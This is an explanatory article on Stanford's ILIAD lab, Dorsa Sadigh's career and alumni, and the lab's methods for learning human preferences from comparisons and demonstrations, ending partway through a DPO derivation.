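# Stanford's ILIAD Lab and Dorsa Sadigh's Research on Learning Human Preferences

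## The lab and its people

The Stanford Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD) studies how robots and other AI agents can work safely with people. Dorsa Sadigh, an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering, leads the lab. The lab describes its mission as developing theoretical foundations for human-robot and human-AI interaction, and divides the work into mathematical and practical parts. In the mathematical part, researchers express interaction as a formal problem and design learning and control algorithms for it, using tools from game theory, cognitive science, optimization and representation learning (methods by which a program finds compact descriptions of data). In the practical part, they develop algorithms that let physical robots coordinate, collaborate or compete with people, or influence them.

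A robot needs some estimate of what people want in order to behave well around them, but people are bad at writing this down in a form a machine can use. Much of the lab's work starts from this difficulty, which is also central to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. That is why a robotics lab comes up in that field.

### Sadigh's career

Sadigh earned a bachelor's degree in 2012 and a doctorate in 2017, both in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. Her doctoral thesis was titled *Safe and Interactive Autonomy: Control, Learning, and Verification*. She began with verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that an algorithm or machine behaves correctly. In *Dorsa Sadigh*, a first-person profile published by Stanford Engineering, she recalls spending the first three years of her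 doctorate on whether anyone could prove that an autonomous car was safe. She then came to think that one of the biggest obstacles was how the people around the car interact with it and how it influences them.

Towards the end of her doctorate, she started working with Anca Dragan, a roboticist who had just joined the Berkeley faculty, and she credits Dragan's example with making her think she could become a professor too. In their 2016 work from this period, an autonomous car plans its driving by considering how its actions will affect a human driver. MIT Technology Review's *Dorsa Sadigh* (2021), written for the magazine's annual list of innovators under 35, describes this work as widely cited.

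Sadigh joined Stanford as an assistant professor in 2017. An early biography, Stanford's *Dorsa Sadigh* (2017), placed her research at the intersection of control theory, formal methods (the field that includes verification) and human-robot interaction. She is also a senior fellow at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Her current biography, Stanford HAI's *Dorsa Sadigh*, places her work at the intersection of robot learning and human-robot interaction, and no longer mentions formal methods.

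By 2025 she was an associate professor, and the speaker biography in Robotics: Science and Systems' *Early Career Spotlight* also lists her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Her Stanford faculty profile, *Dorsa Sadigh*, shows a partial leave from June 2025 through May 2027 without giving a reason. She has taught CS 221, Stanford's course on the principles and techniques of AI. In June 2020 she gave a plenary talk at the annual workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre concerned with keeping AI beneficial to people.

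The lab's research topics have changed along with Sadigh's. Much of its early work was about cars, covering traffic that mixes human and autonomous drivers and the robustness of cars that reason about people. From 2019 to 2021, a large share of its papers dealt with learning reward functions from people's choices, assistive robot arms, and robots that influence their partners. A paper on robots that influence their partners won the best paper award at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning. The lab then turned to large models. Stanford ILIAD's *News* announced 23 accepted papers during 2024, only two of which have human feedback in the title. Many of the others are about large shared datasets of robot motion or "generalist" robot policies, which are single trained models that can carry out many different tasks. Sadigh's 2025 spotlight talk was also about generalist policies and ended with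 Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's robot model.

The lab still studies people. One of the newest entries in Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* is a 2026 case study of whether people enjoy having a robot as a trainer. But most of the lab's classic papers on preferences are several years old, and it now spends much of its effort on getting robots to perform tasks competently.

### Where the alumni went

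In August 2026 the lab had twelve doctoral students, half of whom had a second adviser. Stanford ILIAD's *People* page also listed thirteen former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and the job each took next. Four of them have become professors.

Erdem Bıyık, a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, has stayed closest to the lab's work on preferences. According to *About Me*, Bıyık then held a postdoctoral position at the Center for Human-Compatible AI with Dragan and Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the centre. Bıyık is now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California and runs the Learning and Interactive Robot Autonomy Lab (Lira Lab). Bıyık's main interest, according to Lira Lab's *People*, is algorithms that let robots learn efficiently from various forms of human feedback. A 2026 paper by Yutai Zhou and Bıyık, listed in Lira Lab's *Publications*,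 is on active reward learning from preferences, or choosing good questions to ask a person, which was also the subject of Sadigh's 2017 paper.

Dylan Losey, a postdoctoral researcher at ILIAD in 2019 and 2020, went to Virginia Tech, where the Collaborative Robotics Lab's *People* now lists him as an associate professor of mechanical engineering. His group aims to help robots understand their human partners and the partners understand the robots, according to Virginia Tech's *Collaborative Robotics Lab*. Virginia Tech's *Dylan Losey named John R. Jones III Faculty Fellow* (2026) reports that the university gave him a fellowship for mid-career faculty in April 2026.

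Siddharth Karamcheti finished his doctorate in 2025 and went first to the Toyota Research Institute. Georgia Tech's *Siddharth Karamcheti* now lists him as an assistant professor of interactive computing. In Georgia Tech's *Incoming Professor Envisions World of Humans and Robots Working Together*, he complains that the field's videos of humanoid robots folding laundry never include a person, and says he wants to work on the missing collaboration between people and robots. Yuchen Cui, a postdoctoral researcher from 2022 to 2024, left to become an assistant professor at the University of California, Los Angeles.

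The rest went into industry. Minae Kwon and Andy Shih joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Priya Sundaresan, who finished in 2026, went to Google DeepMind, as Shuang Li had done the year before. Joey Hejna went to Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, and Suneel Belkhale to Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots. Jennifer Grannen joined Walden Robotics, which the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake and others started in January 2026. According to Tedrake in the programme of the Conference on Robot Learning, CoRL (2026), the company had its first robot working on a live production site two months later. Two earlier graduates, Mengxi Li and Zhangjie Cao, went into finance.

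Companies that train language models on human preferences use a mathematical model of choice that ILIAD also uses. The model is much older than the lab or the companies, so they did not need to hire from ILIAD to get it, and the two moves to Anthropic are weak evidence that they got it that way.

### From proofs to preferences

Sadigh's earlier work on verification helps explain the lab's interest in preferences. To verify a system, an engineer needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the system must do. The engineer then proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the environment model allows.

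Sanjit Seshia, Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), set out five challenges that arise when the system contains machine learning:

- Engineers struggle to model the environment, above all when there are people in it.
- They often have no precise specification. No formula says what a pedestrian looks like.
- A learned component can have millions of parameters and may go on changing after release, so the usual ways of modelling a system break down.
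- The tools for generating test data and checking such systems do not scale well.
- Engineers would prefer to build a system that is correct by construction, and for learned components they have few ways to do it.

In the same year, Sadigh and Ashish Kapoor addressed uncertainty about the environment in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, for example "for the next ten seconds, stay more than half a metre from the obstacle". A robot with noisy sensors can never be certain that it will comply, because it does not know exactly where the obstacle is. Sadigh and Kapoor's version therefore requires that, given the robot's current estimate of the obstacle's position, the distance exceed half a metre with a probability of, say, at least 95%. The robot looks for the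 most efficient motion that meets this requirement. As its estimate becomes more precise, it can pass closer to the obstacle.

This works for a chair, but a person complicates both the environment model and the specification. The engineer cannot fix the environment model in advance, because what the person does next depends on what the robot does now. The specification is a worse problem. An engineer can specify a distance of half a metre, but not "bring me my coffee the way I like it", and two people in the same kitchen may like it differently. The person in some sense has the missing specification but cannot recite it. People can usually look at two attempts and say which was better, though, and the learning method in the 2017 paper relies on that ability.

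The change of method gives up some certainty. A proof holds for every case that the model covers, but an estimate of someone's preferences can be wrong, and the robot will then pursue the wrong goal. Still, a proof is of little use if it shows that a robot meets a specification nobody wanted.

### The basic concepts

Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen has to carry a mug of coffee to someone working at a laptop. One complete motion of the arm, from picking up the mug to setting it down, is a *trajectory*, a sequence of states (where the arm and mug are) and actions (how the motors move).

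The robot describes each trajectory by a few measured properties, its *features*. Here there are two, the time the delivery takes and the closest that the mug comes to the laptop. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that says how much it counts and in which direction. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, and the rule that produces the score is the *reward function*:

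R(trajectory) = w₁ × (seconds taken) + w₂ × (centimetres from the laptop)

A cautious owner might have weights of −0.5 and 0.1, so every second subtracts half a point and every centimetre of clearance adds a tenth of a point. An impatient owner might have weights of −1 and 0.05, so the two owners score the same pair of motions differently.

| Motion | Time | Closest distance to laptop | Reward, cautious owner | Reward, impatient owner |
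|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 s | 30 cm | −1 | −6.5 |
| B | 6 s | 10 cm | −2 | −5.5 |

The cautious owner prefers the slow, wide motion A, and the impatient owner prefers B. All the scores are negative, but only how they compare matters.

A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each situation, and a *trajectory* is what results when the robot follows its policy from start to finish. Once the robot knows the reward function, it can look for a policy that scores well using planning or reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. But the robot does not know the weights and has to infer them from what the person does. The person might give a *demonstration* by taking hold of the arm and steering it through the task. Or the robot might make a *preference query*, showing the person motions A and B and asking which is better.

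To learn from the reply, the robot needs an assumption about how replies relate to rewards. If people always chose the option with the higher reward, one careless answer could rule out the true weights for good. The lab's standard assumption is milder. People are *noisily rational*: they usually pick the better option, and they slip more often when the options are close. As a formula, the probability that a person picks A over B is

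P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

where exp is the exponential function. It turns any score, negative ones included, into a positive number, and the formula then gives each option its share of the total. Dividing top and bottom by exp R(A) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

so that only the difference between the two rewards matters. With no difference the person is tossing a coin. A difference of 1, as in the table, gives a 73% chance of picking the better option; a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 more than 99%. With more than two options on show, the bottom line becomes a sum over all of them.

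Statisticians call the two-option formula the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. The formula follows if the person judges each option with an independent random error, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and then picks whichever option seems better.

The size of the weights reflects how consistently someone chooses as well as what they like. If the cautious owner's weights both double, to −1 and 0.2, every pair of motions keeps the same ranking, but the difference between A and B grows from 1 to 2 and the owner now picks A 88% of the time. From the answers alone, the robot cannot distinguish a person who cares little about the laptop and the time from one who cares a great deal but answers carelessly.

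The assumption is also weak when people make consistent mistakes, because these don't cancel out over many questions as random ones do. If a person always overrates small risks, for example, the robot will fit weights to that error and grow more confident in them with each answer. Sadigh gave talks in the summer of 2020 titled *When Our Human Modeling Assumptions Fail*, and the subtitle of the first listed three sources of trouble: risk, the conventions that partners settle into, and changes in people over time.

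## Learning what a person wants by asking for comparisons

When a person chooses between two motions, the robot gets at most one bit of information. If the robot chooses its questions badly, the person can therefore lose patience before it has learned much. ILIAD's main work on preferences is on how to choose good questions.

### The loop

The robot starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights the person might have. If it has no information about the person, it treats all weights as equally likely. It then chooses a preference query, gets an answer, updates the distribution and repeats the process with a new query. To update the distribution, it uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the probability that someone with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

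Suppose the kitchen robot has narrowed the possibilities to the cautious owner and the impatient owner, with a 50% probability for each. It shows motions A and B from the earlier table. The cautious owner picks the slow, wide motion A 73% of the time, and the impatient owner picks it 27% of the time. If the person picks A, the robot's probability for the cautious owner rises to 73%. A second answer of the same kind raises it to 88%, while a contrary answer returns it to 50%. The robot therefore needs only about one more question to make up for a careless reply.

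There are infinitely many candidates, so the program uses a random sample of them. It also plans only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable.

### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues chose each query to remove as much "volume" as possible from the space of candidate weights. In the kitchen example, the two probabilities shrink from 0.5 each to 0.37 and 0.13 before the robot rescales them, so their total falls from 1 to 0.5. That loss is the volume removed. The method calculates the expected loss for each of the two possible answers to a query and looks for the query whose smaller loss is largest. A good first question in Twenty Questions works similarly, ruling out about half of the possibilities whatever the reply.

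The method also builds its queries from scratch. For a driving question, the program adjusts the starting positions, the movements of the other cars and the two sequences of steering and acceleration until no further change would increase the volume removed. It considers only motions that the car could physically make.

Sadigh and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. They measured *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the estimated ones, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Their method approached the true reward faster than either a method that did not choose its queries actively or one that did not synthesise them.

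They then ran a user study, in which the method learned similar reward functions for different participants. People may largely agree about driving, or the features may have been too coarse to show how they differ. Someone has to choose the features by hand, and the method learns only how much each one counts. In later experiments with the simulator, the lab described a trajectory by its distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and distance from other vehicles. A passenger who hates being jolted could not express that through those four features, however many questions the robot asked.

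The method came with a guarantee, which Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) restate in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. A robot that looks one question ahead removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Asking about three times as many is enough to remove at least 95% as much volume. The guarantee ignores errors from sampling and imperfect optimisation, and it is useful only if removing volume amounts to learning.

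### Asking easy questions

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that a query made of two identical trajectories is an optimal query under volume removal, even though it teaches the robot nothing. Whatever the person's weights, the chance of picking either option is 50%, so every candidate set of weights loses half of its probability. The total also falls by half, and no two-option query can do better on this measure. But rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 restores the original distribution.

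Volume removal had worked in practice because the optimiser seldom finds the highest-scoring query. It usually stops at another high-scoring query, which tends to be more informative. Even so, the questions can be very hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that knows only that its user's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. A query that splits this range in half might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could tell apart.

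Their replacement is *information gain*, the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. It equals

information gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty about the answer)

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The robot calculates the second term for each candidate set of weights and averages the results. A query scores well if the robot cannot predict the answer but the person would find it easy to answer, whatever their weights are.

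The difference shows when two equally likely hypotheses assign higher reward to opposite options, by the same margin d. The robot predicts a 50–50 answer whatever d is, so volume removal gives every such query the same score.

| Reward difference d | Chance of picking the preferred option | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
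| 1 | 73% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 4 | 98% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.13 bits | 0.87 bits |

The kitchen query has d = 1. If the robot showed two motions that differed four times as much in both time and clearance, d would be 4, and a single answer would raise the robot's confidence from 50% to 98%. Choosing queries by information gain favours this larger difference without a separate term for how easy the question is to answer, and it takes about as much computation as volume removal.

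### When to stop

Answering questions takes a person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each query from its information gain. The robot asks the query with the highest net value and stops once every query's net value is negative. If the penalty for a question in the kitchen is 0.2 bits, the robot should skip the d = 1 query and ask the d = 4 one.

The designer still has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time. In their main test of the rule, Bıyık and colleagues used a penalty that was lower for queries in which one feature differed much more than the rest. They set the size of the penalty by observing when learning levelled off in 100 simulated users, then tested it on 100 others. The robot stopped asking questions close to the best point in all the simulated environments.

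The theory behind this is less secure than it first seemed. The 2019 paper gave information gain a guarantee like the one for volume removal. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues withdrew it in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020; published in a journal in 2021), because a surprising answer can make the next question more valuable than any question was before. They also noted that the volume removal guarantee implies little about learning, because it counts volume before rescaling. They kept the proof that the stopping rule is optimal, but that proof assumes no later question will be worth more than the best one available now. A robot that adapts its questions to the answers may therefore sometimes stop too early.

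### Testing the two methods

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated environments: an abstract mathematical system, the driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (a wheeled base with one arm) reaching past obstacles. They drew 100 random sets of true weights and let the program choose from 500,000 ready-made queries. Information gain learned faster in all four environments, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. It still learned faster when users could also answer "About Equal". That option helps volume removal because a query with two identical trajectories is then no longer optimal. The simulated users answered according to the same noisily rational model that the robot assumed, which is about the best case for either method.

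The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. On a seven-point scale, people rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They were also less likely to say they could not tell the options apart on these questions, and this difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing.

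At the end, participants in the two simulations saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left out the Fetch robot because computing its best trajectories would have taken too long. The study therefore shows that the physical robot's questions were easier, but not that it learned a better reward.

### Starting from a demonstration

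Comparisons are a slow way to find roughly where the weights lie. A demonstration gives much more information at once, but people are often clumsy when they steer a robot arm, and they may not want a robot to act as they do. For example, people tend to want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined the two in a method called DemPref. The person first gives a demonstration, and the robot raises the probability of the weights under which that demonstration scores well:

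probability of weights after the demonstration ∝ exp(β × reward of the demonstration) × probability before

The number β sets how much the demonstration counts, and a designer who expects clumsy steering sets it low. The result is then used as the prior for the comparisons. If the owner in the kitchen steers the arm well clear of the laptop, the robot starts by favouring weights that reward distance from it, and its questions then determine how large that reward should be.

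In simulation, one demonstration and 10 queries brought the robot as close to the true reward as 30 queries alone in the driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a Fetch reaching task. In the Fetch task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations were worse than one because poor ones led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

A variant called iterated correction adds the demonstration as a third option, asks the person to rank all three, and keeps the top-ranked one for the next question. It helped most when the demonstration was poor.

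Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its arm low. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and a standard method that learned from five demonstrations alone. People judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future training (p = 0.02 for both). In many cases the robot trained on demonstrations alone never reached for the goal. It had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, and in one of the test layouts the obstacle was closer than in training.

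However, people did not find DemPref easier to use (p = 0.30). Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each query, and one could not work out what the comparisons were about. The study chose queries by volume removal, and choosing them by information gain might have made the comparisons clearer. The study was also small and tested only one reaching task, and it provides little evidence about tasks whose relevant features people would struggle to name.

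In the journal article, Bıyık and colleagues proved that collecting demonstrations before asking comparison questions yields at least as much information as collecting them afterward. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. The proof assumes that demonstrations also follow the noisily rational model.

### Other kinds of question and answer

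The lab has varied nearly every part of the loop. Bıyık and Sadigh generated queries in batches of ten to shorten the wait, though this required more queries. One of their algorithms repeatedly finds the two most similar queries in a pool and discards the less informative one to avoid redundant questions in the batch.

Other work replaced the weighted sum of features with a *Gaussian process*, a flexible statistical model that can fit curved relationships, such as a preference for moderate speed over both slow and fast. This model still needs features as input. Another version replaces the either-or choice with a slider, so people can also show how strongly they prefer one option.

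Rankings are useful when the answers come from a group. If half of a household picks A over B, the members may all be indifferent, or they may be split into two camps with opposite tastes. Rankings of several options show which preferences tend to occur together, so the robot can learn several distinct reward functions instead of one average that might suit nobody. The lab gathered many of its querying techniques into APReL, a software library that works with any simulated environment that follows the OpenAI Gym standard.

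### Different weights, same behaviour

Information gain treats uncertainty about every weight as equally worth removing. But a person cares about what the robot does, and many different weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the kitchen robot will only work at a counter well away from the laptop. Every motion it can make there keeps nearly the same distance from the laptop, so the weight on that distance hardly affects which motion it chooses. If the robot asks its questions in a simulator where motions pass close to the laptop, it will still use some questions to estimate that weight.

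*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), by Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues including Bıyık, Dragan and Russell, proposed a way to avoid this. For each possible query and answer, the method considers the weights that would remain plausible, compares them in pairs, and scores how alike the resulting rewards are for the purpose at hand. It asks the query with the highest expected score. If the purpose is to rank certain trajectories, for example, further questions have no value once all the plausible weights rank them in the same order, even if the weights themselves remain uncertain. Information gain is a special case of this method, with a particular choice of score.

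Ellis and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem, a simulated assistive robot and a language task. They report that it improved on information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that carry over to new settings. The designer must also choose a measure of similarity and, for some measures, supply trajectories typical of where the robot will work. An earlier alternative selects queries by *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the wrong weights. It needs a fast way to compute the best trajectory for any candidate weights, which many robots lack.

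### Work since 2025

Much of the recent work on choosing preference queries still uses information gain but changes other parts of the method. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) takes the criterion from Bıyık and colleagues and makes it workable for rewards computed by a neural network, where sampling candidates is much harder than with a handful of weights. *CRED* (2026) also keeps the criterion but searches for queries differently, generating trajectories from sampled reward weights while designing the environment to bring out the differences between them.

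A third paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), models which features a person will attend to in each query, whereas the standard formula assumes that people weigh every feature whenever they answer. The robot then focuses its comparisons on the features it still has too little information about.

Other papers depart further from the 2019 method. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), a robot can ask for a preference, ask someone to teach it a skill, do the task itself or leave it to the person. The paper compares its planning method with a baseline that weighs information gain against cost. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) chooses the feedback that would reduce ambiguity most in the worst case, when its content is least helpful, rather than on average.

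*Improving through Interaction* (2026) raises a more direct objection, which is that the questions become hard again once the robot has nearly found the right weights. By then the robot can predict every answer except those between options that tie under its estimate, and such options nearly tie for the person as well. With a linear reward, they also tend to score close to zero, so the person sees mediocre motions just when the robot has learned what a good one looks like. The paper's method, CMA-ES-IG, combines information gain with an evolutionary search that moves towards the options people rank highly. The 2019 stopping rule could also end the questioning before this stage, if the designer has valued the person's time correctly.

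## Learning from preferences with neural networks, and from language and demonstrations

The methods in the previous section learn a handful of weights for features that someone has to choose. A neural network doesn't need hand-chosen features. It takes in the robot's state and action at each moment and outputs a reward, and the rewards over a whole motion add up to its score. The noisily rational formula uses the scores of two motions to predict which one the person will choose, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the person's answers. Such a network could learn that a passenger hates being jolted even if no engineer had thought to include jolts as a feature.

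A network also needs many more answers, because it has thousands of adjustable numbers and each answer still carries at most one bit. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) report that earlier methods needed up to 50,000 comparisons to solve some tasks in Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a window. A program made those comparisons by looking up the true reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to make such comparisons, and each one took three to five seconds. At that rate, 50,000 comparisons would take one person between 40 and 70 hours.

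### Pretraining on earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers should need less teaching to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh therefore trained a reward network on ten earlier tasks by *meta-learning*, which searches for starting weights that can be adapted to any of the tasks in a few training steps. For a new task, the robot shows the user pairs of short clips of its behaviour and asks which is better. It adapts the network to the answers and practises against the predicted reward. After each batch of answers, it returns to the pretrained weights and adapts them again to all the answers so far. Results were worse without this reset.

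On six new Meta-World tasks, the method used a twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE, a leading earlier method, and still reached nearly 100% success on almost all the tasks. It needed 200 comparisons for the easiest tasks and 2,500 for the hardest. But pretraining used ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million comparisons in all. A program could label these because the rewards for the earlier tasks were known. Where rewards are unknown, Hejna and Sadigh suggest using old policies to label the comparisons. For example, a clip from the door-opening policy would count as better door-opening than a clip from any other policy.

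These savings made it practical to use a person's answers. One expert user trained policies for four simulated tasks with 36 to 100 comparisons each, in sessions of about 22 minutes to an hour. With the same number of answers, PEBBLE could not learn to close a window, but it made progress on closing a door, which a robot can do by slamming its arm into the door. The pretrained reward had learned from earlier tasks to favour grasping the handle first, which was of little use for closing the door.

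The robot chose the pairs of clips on which several reward networks disagreed most, but the two clips in a pair often looked identical to the user. Volume removal had caused a similar problem. Hejna and Sadigh let the user skip questions and chose half of the Meta-World questions at random. In a separate test with four users, performance held up as long as at least about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

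They also transferred policies trained in simulation with program-generated answers to a physical Franka arm. In a reaching task, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from the target on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE, but the task counted only stops within 2.5 centimetres as successes.

### Removing the reward model

Even with fewer questions, the robot still has to train a reward network and then run reinforcement learning on its output, so errors in the first pass into the second. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, dropped the reward network. They used the *Q-function*, which many reinforcement learning algorithms compute anyway. Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy:

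Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ, a number no greater than 1, discounts later rewards. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

If an action has a Q-value of 10 and leads to a state worth 9, its reward must be 1 when γ = 1. The algorithm calculates the rewards that the current Q-function implies, puts them into the noisily rational formula, and adjusts the Q-function to fit the person's answers. Reinforcement learning updates improve the policy at the same time.

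Adding the same amount to every reward leaves comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, but it raises every Q-value, so the values can grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this with a penalty on large rewards. When they removed the penalty, the score on one task that involved moving a can fell from 58 to 14.

They tested the method with real human preferences on eight simulated tasks. It matched or beat their own version of the standard method on six, though its average was higher on only two. The gain was mostly in simplicity and consistency, with 20% fewer parameters and less variation between runs. Training was sometimes unstable because the implied reward and the policy both keep changing.

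### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed reinforcement learning as well, starting from a different account of what people judge. Suppose the kitchen robot earns a reward only when the mug reaches its owner. One clip shows it moving towards the owner and another shows it moving away, and both end before a delivery. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so the standard formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

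Earlier work by Bradley Knox, one of the co-authors, and others had proposed that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which each action falls short of the best one available. The negative of regret is called the *advantage*:

advantage(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Q\* is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally, and V\* is the value of acting optimally from the start. The new model of choice puts advantages where the rewards used to be:

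P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(total advantage in clip 1) / (exp(total advantage in clip 1) + exp(total advantage in clip 2))

The next step uses *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the best policy keeps some randomness and gives better actions higher probability. If π\*(a|s) is the probability that this policy picks action a in state s, then

π\*(a|s) = exp(advantage(s, a) / α), and therefore advantage(s, a) = α × log π\*(a|s)

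where α sets how random the policy is. The advantage is therefore just a rescaled log-probability, and the policy can take its place in the model of choice. Let L₁ and L₂ be the sums of the log-probabilities that the policy in training gives to the actions in each clip. Leaving out discounting,

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (L₁ − L₂)))

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the person's actual choice. Suppose α is 1 and each clip has two actions. The policy gives the actions in clip 1 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.2. It gives those in clip 2 probabilities of 0.25 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.05. The predicted chance that the person chooses clip 1 is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. The loss is 0.22 if they choose clip 1 and 1.61 if they choose clip 2. Training lowers the loss by making the actions in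 chosen clips more likely relative to those in rejected ones.

Hejna and colleagues proved that this recovers the best policy if people judge by regret and provide unlimited comparisons. With limited data, very different policies can have the same loss. Suppose a person likes two actions equally and never sees a third. A policy that chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one that chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, even though the second mostly takes an action nobody has judged. The remedy is to multiply L for the rejected clip by a number below 1, so that policies that stay close to the recorded actions have a lower loss than those that don't.

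The main tests used recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time on six Meta-World tasks. The table compares the method with learning a reward and then running reinforcement learning. In the first pair of columns, the robot had exact positions, and a program compared every pair of 2,500 clips. In the second pair of columns, the robot had camera images and 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 clips.

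| Task | Reward first, positions | Contrastive, positions | Reward first, images | Contrastive, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 70.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Button Press | 16.2% | 24.5% | 27.2% | 31.3% |
| Door Open | 69.0% | 80.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Drawer Open | 71.1% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| Plate Slide | 49.6% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 61.0% |
| Sweep Into | 60.6% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 72.0% |

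The contrastive method did better than the other method on every task when there were many comparisons, and the two did about equally well when there were few. On images, it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the other method, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

The program that made these comparisons judged by regret, as the method assumes. Results were mixed with 100 or 500 real human preferences on simulated walking and hopping, even after a second model used those answers to label many more pairs. The contrastive method scored 109 against 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the one person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules instead of judging by regret. If so, the method is sensitive to how people judge, and it cannot determine this from their answers alone.

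### Parallel work and influence in RLHF

RLHF is now best known as a way to train language models, but Christiano and colleagues used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Their paper appeared in June 2017, a month before Sadigh and colleagues presented their active method. Both teams modelled people's choices with the same formula. Sadigh's team learned weights for hand-chosen features and built each question from scratch, while Christiano's team trained neural networks on one- to two-second clips of the agent's own behaviour and asked about the pairs of clips on which three networks disagreed most. Christiano's team called this selection method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

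Their approach could handle much more complicated behaviour. It nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in simulated robot tasks, using 700 human comparisons. With 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had a reward function for.

Christiano and colleagues cite no paper by Sadigh. They trace their approach to work from 2012 by Akrour and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues, so the two 2017 papers look like parallel developments. The one indirect link is that Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Russell and Sadigh's co-author Dragan had helped develop. By 2022, the work of Christiano and colleagues had influenced Sadigh's. Hejna and Sadigh cited it and trained their reward network on clips in much the same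 way.

A similar question arises over *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Standard RLHF maximises reward r while penalising the model for drifting from a reference model, π_ref. The best policy for answering prompt x with text y is then

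π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

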